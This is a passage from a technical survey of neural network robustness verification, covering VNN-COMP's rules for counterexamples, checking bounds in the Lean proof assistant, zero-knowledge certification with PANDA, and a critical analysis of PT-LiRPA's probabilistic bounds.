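Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the tolerance changes the problem, because a network that is safe within the stated radius may be unsafe slightly beyond it. One tool could then prove the property while another found a counterexample to it, and the rules would accept both results.

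In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program and sorted the results as follows:

| Input | Output in the reference program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within the specification | Violates the property exactly | Correct, and overrules other tools' proofs |
| Within the specification | Violates it only if allowed an error of 0.0001 | Full points, but does not overrule proofs |

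Suppose a tool submits an input at which it computes a margin of −0.00002, but the reference program computes 0.00003. The tool gets its points, and a competing tool that claimed a proof loses no points.

Such cases stay unresolved because the reference program rounds too. Its output differs from the ideal network's, and another version or processor might put the margin on the other side of zero. Always using the same program makes the verdict reproducible, but not necessarily true of other implementations. Some borderline cases are unavoidable because the true margin changes continuously with the original image. Between an image where it is positive and one where it is negative, it takes every small positive value. The tolerance is also in the same units as the logits, so dividing every logit by 1,000 would bring a margin of 0.05 within it.

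Proofs get no comparable check, so a false one stands unless some tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Recomputing the bound in a proof assistant

A separate program can check a proof by recomputing the intermediate results that the verifier outputs. Checking is easier than finding a good bound. For example, a checker only has to confirm that α-CROWN's slopes lie between 0 and 1, not repeat the search that found them.

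TorchLean checks reported bounds in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. It defines the network inside Lean as a graph of operations with exact meanings. An outside verifier supplies the pre-activation bounds, the linear bounds, the slopes and any on/off splits. The checker repeats each step and accepts the certificate only if its numbers match the verifier's and the final bound proves the property.

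George and colleagues compared Lean's own bounds with those of an outside verifier on 30 MNIST instances:

| Where the bounds come from | Method | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | IBP | 0 | 6.1 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.6 s |
| Lean | CROWN with α slopes | 6 | 14.2 s |
| Outside verifier, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.4 s |
| Outside verifier, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.7 s |

Lean certified fewer than half as many instances as the outside verifier. The other seven results would count as checked only after a successful replay in Lean. On a simpler task, classifying 8-by-8-pixel digits with a linear classifier, which has no ReLUs to relax, Lean certified 318 of 360 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 and took about 0.03 milliseconds per image.

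Lean's check of the 30 MNIST instances used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which its kernel cannot reason about, so the results still assume that rounding did not make them wrong. TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic, but it is very slow. In a separate experiment on a neural controller, one stage took about 20 minutes with this model, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary software. Even a result checked with this model assumes that the particular GPU behaves like the model.

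### Proving a bound without revealing the network

Recomputing a bound requires the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this with PANDA, a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let a reader check that a statement is true without learning anything else.

The owner first publishes a commitment, which hides the weights but prevents the owner from changing them later. The network's architecture, the image and the radius are public. The owner then runs CROWN and proves that every step followed the rules. For a ReLU, this means showing that the upper line is the chord and that the lower line has slope 0 or 1. For an S-shaped function, checking at most four points is enough to show that a line bounds the curve. The distance between the two is smallest either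 at an end of the range or where they have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points.

These are average costs on one processor core for MNIST networks:

| Network | Making the proof | Checking it | Size of proof | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons each, ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons each, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
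| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons each, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

Checking a proof takes 20 to 30 times as long as running CROWN on these networks, so the benefit of using a proof is secrecy. The timed program does not yet provide that secrecy because it uses simpler versions of the cryptography. Zhong and colleagues expect the full versions to take only slightly longer.

Rounding is a more serious limitation. The cryptography works with whole numbers, so PANDA scales and rounds every weight and bound. The proof shows that the rounded numbers satisfy the required equations, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that this implies robustness, even for the rounded network. On MNIST, the bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3% on average, and PANDA accepted every claim that CROWN had certified. But the experiments included only such claims, so they could not have revealed false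 certificates created by rounding. A rival system, Azkaban, proves a limit on the rounding error, but its proofs are larger and take longer to generate.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

PT-LiRPA's lower bounds are, by design, not certain to hold. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, run up to 350,000 random inputs from the perturbation set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest pre-activation values. They use these values in place of guaranteed bounds, then compute the final bound with an ordinary backward pass.

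A sampled range can never be wider than the true one, so sampling can make the reported lower bound too high, which is unsafe. In the earlier example with margin 100 − Σ ReLU(x_i), the chords are exact and the true margin is 0. If sampling found only values between −0.99 and 0.99 for each x_i, the chords would be slightly too low at x_i = 1, and the bound would be 0.5.

A bound computed from sampled ranges can still be valid if the relaxation is loose enough elsewhere to offset the error in those ranges. In a small example from the paper, the network's true minimum is −33 and CROWN's bound is −42. The lowest output among 10,000 samples is −32.82, which is above the true minimum and so is not a lower bound, but the backward pass with sampled ranges gives −34.4, which is valid.

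The first of the paper's two statistical claims concerns the share of inputs covered. After n random samples, the probability that at least a fraction R of all inputs have values above the lowest one sampled is 1 − Rⁿ. Being 99% sure of covering 99.9% of inputs therefore takes about 4,600 samples. The paper applies this formula to both ends of the range at once, but covering both takes about 6,600 samples. In either case, the worst input may be in the 0.1% left out.

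The second claim covers every input, and it requires widening each range by an amount estimated from the spacing of the most extreme samples. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most p, all the ranges in a network with m neurons are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This guarantee relies on an assumption about how the extreme values are distributed and on a formula that holds only in the limit of many samples.

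Marzari and colleagues report large gains from sampling, at a stated confidence of at least 99%. The average radius was 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's on seven networks, with ten images each. α,β-CROWN left six of 24 TinyImageNet instances from the 2022 competition undecided. The version with sampling declared all six safe and cut the total time from 1,430 seconds to 426. They describe the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but 99% confidence allows a 1% chance of error.

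There are reasons to doubt even the 99% confidence. One of the MNIST networks has a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, where standard methods already compute every pre-activation range exactly. Any narrower range must leave out values that allowed inputs produce, yet PT-LiRPA's reported radius is 1.6 times CROWN's. For 99% confidence across all 1,024 neurons, p would have to be below about 0.000005. But in the paper's test on this network, PT-LiRPA became looser than α-CROWN once p fell below 0.005, which is hard to reconcile with the reported gains.

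Random sampling also misses most of the range when there are many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and each pixel can change by up to ε. An attacker can change the sum by 784ε by shifting every pixel in the same direction, but random changes mostly cancel, and the largest change in 350,000 samples is typically about 75ε.

Even if the 99% figure were right, PT-LiRPA's output could exceed the true margin, which a certified lower bound cannot do, and it could change when the program is rerun with new samples. With a 1% chance of error per image, we could expect invalid bounds for up to ten of 1,000 images, without knowing which ones. A larger radius from PT-LiRPA is therefore not evidence that it has closed more of the gap than CROWN.
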